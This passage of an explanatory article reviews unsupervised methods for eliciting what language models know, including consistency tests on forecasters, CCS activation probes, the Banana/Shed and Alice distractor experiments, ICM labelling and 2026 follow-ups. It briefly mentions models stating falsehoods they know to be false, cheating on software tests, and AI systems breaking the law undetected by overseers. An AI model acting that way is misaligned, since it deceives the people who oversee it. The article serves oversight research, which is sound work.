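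| Compared with the Brier score | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from all ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general exam for language models | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Scores on the exam, which is unrelated to forecasting, predicted accuracy almost as well as the combined profit did. As the team acknowledges, much of the correlation may arise because better models do better at everything. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical sampling, did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional rule in the second row, which did well on both sets of questions, also looks promising, but its figures are probably too high because it was one of the best of ten rules on a small selection of models.

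These correlations help rank forecasters, but they don't show which of a model's forecasts are wrong. To correct inconsistencies, the team built a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest consistent ones, as defined by the trader's best prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

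A forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything. Suppose it answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question, treats all the questions as independent, and multiplies to get the probability of a combination. For two unrelated events A and B, it gives these forecasts:

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| Not A | 0.5 |
| B, given A | 0.5 |
| Both A and B | 0.25 |
| A or B or both | 0.75 |

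These are the correct probabilities for two fair coins, so they obey every law of probability and no trader can make a guaranteed profit from them. But the forecaster gives the same answers whatever A and B are. Its Brier score on single questions is always 0.25, because each of those forecasts is 0.5 away from the outcome.

A forecaster that is certain of one possible future in every detail gives answers that never contradict one another. But if every detail of that future is wrong, its Brier score on single questions is 1, the worst possible.

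Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies three of their ten rules. They expect that satisfying many different rules is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. That may be true of models trained to be accurate, but a model trained to satisfy the rules could learn to answer 50% every time.

### Looking inside the model

The tests so far use only what a model writes, and a model can write something false even when it has the information to answer correctly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to recover that information from the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates while it processes a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses logical consistency in place of an answer key:

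1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for each text.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference caused by the words themselves.
4. Find a weighted sum of the activations, called a direction, that converts each text into a probability of being true.

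If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the method chooses the weights that minimize the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so it is also zero for the useless solution of 0.5 for every text. The second term prevents this solution by pushing one of the two probabilities toward 0. With p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, it is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

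On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A similar probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. When the team began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, beginning with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers.

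The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher accuracy. This requires knowing some right answers, but they also outline a way to choose without any.

### Why any feature will do

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the conditions perfectly.

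Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is 0, so the second term is

[min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0.

Both terms are squares, so the loss cannot be negative. The method's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which equals h.

For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats birds?" has 12 letters, so p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0. The loss is zero, but the resulting answer, "yes", is wrong.

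A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose that, for any probe, p⁺ is replaced with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions. The sum of the two probabilities is as far from 1 as before, so the first term doesn't change. The second term doesn't change either, as long as it treats values near 1 the same way as values near 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original formula. The new probe has the same loss but gives the opposite answers on those questions.

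The theorems show that a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found the truth. Any success has to come from something else, such as which features stand out most in the activations. The theorems don't show that CCS will find a useless feature in practice, because a probe that uses a weighted sum of activations may be unable to express the number of letters in a question, and its probabilities can only approach 0 and 1.

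### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues then planted irrelevant features to see whether CCS would find them. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word every time.

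In a more realistic test, each prompt included a randomly positive or negative opinion from a person called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. They may not have detected her belief itself, since a probe that detected whether the same word appeared twice would give the same result.

In another test, the prompt stated no opinion to copy, but explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. Most were accurate on other topics, so a test that left out companies would have missed the fault.

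Probes trained on the right answers worked well throughout, so the correct information was present in the activations. The planted words had less effect on some models. They often did little to T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, and the team had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect.

### More constraints or a more prominent truth

Burns and colleagues suggest adding more logical rules. A rule that "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true would probably eliminate Banana and Shed. Farquhar and colleagues agree that extra rules could remove such trivial features, but they expect features that represent other people's beliefs to remain. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs can be false without contradicting each other, like those of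 the forecaster who is certain of the wrong future.

Burns has also argued that only a few features will resemble truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short.

A different reply concerns *salience*, how much a feature stands out in the activations. Burns and colleagues replaced CCS with a standard method that finds the direction in which the paired texts differ most. This method does not use logic, but it was right 70.1% of the time, only about one percentage point less than CCS. This suggests that CCS works mainly when truth is the most salient difference left after step 3.

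*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to make truth more prominent by removing features that distract from it. It groups the pairs of texts by similar activations and subtracts each group's average. If the Banana prompts form one group and the Shed prompts another, this removes the difference between them. The method can't use logic to tell a distraction from the truth either, so it depends on the distraction being what separates the groups.

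### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false and gives the set of labels D the score

U(D) = α × Σ ln P(label of one claim, given all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

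where the sum runs over all the claims, the language model supplies the probabilities, and α sets the weight of the first part. That part, *mutual predictability*, is high when the model could guess each label from the others.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four sets of labels are logically consistent. The model has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" means, so it gives the highest score to the set in which honesty and correct code are the more harmless options.

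There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model considers most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If two labels contradict each other, choose the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

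The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on these labels, labels from people, or labels from an answer key. For CCS, it shows the accuracy of the probe itself.

| Task | ICM labels | Human labels or answer key | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
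| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not given |

The model is much better at the last task than people, who were right about 60% of the time. ICM therefore recovered an ability that its human overseers lacked.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another AI model trained to judge replies, so they are less direct evidence than the accuracy figures above.

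Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model had no reason to expect this criterion, and ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues state that the method can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model.

Logic plays a smaller part in ICM than its name suggests. When the team removed the rules against contradictions, accuracy fell only moderately on the question about misconceptions, but on the comparison of replies the search nearly always gave every claim the same label. The rules prevent such useless solutions, while most of the accuracy comes from mutual predictability, and so from what the model has already learned.

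### Unsupervised elicitation in 2026

Theoretical work points to the same dependence. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and several other label-free self-improvement methods as ways to make all the model's answers as probable as possible when taken together. It proves that this works if the original model's probabilities closely approximate the process that produced the data. Overseers can't confirm that the probabilities are this accurate by measuring coherence, because a model with mistaken probabilities can also give coherent answers.

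*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to opinions, including the answers that people in different countries give to survey questions. On one set of questions, a model shown ICM's labels as examples was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when shown the real answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil.

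Countries answer the same questions differently, so labels that are coherent and right for one country can be wrong for another. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' argument that a model can represent many people's beliefs. Something other than coherence has to determine whose beliefs the method recovers.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods under less favourable conditions. They included CCS and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, but not ICM itself. No method performed reliably well on any of the three difficulties they tested.

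The first difficulty was a prominent distraction. When a prompt indicated that someone agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by over ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution, which is less noticeable, usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were true.

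The second difficulty was a shortage of one kind of example. People building a detector for malicious computer commands will mostly have safe ones to train on. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them ranked a malicious sequence of commands above a safe one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

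The third problem was questions without a right answer. The team mixed maths solutions with political opinions and found that the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled questions to the training, helped in some tests but solved none of the three problems reliably.

Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the right answers. They warn that people would have no answers to compare with if they used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice, and might learn only after a catastrophic failure that the method didn't work.
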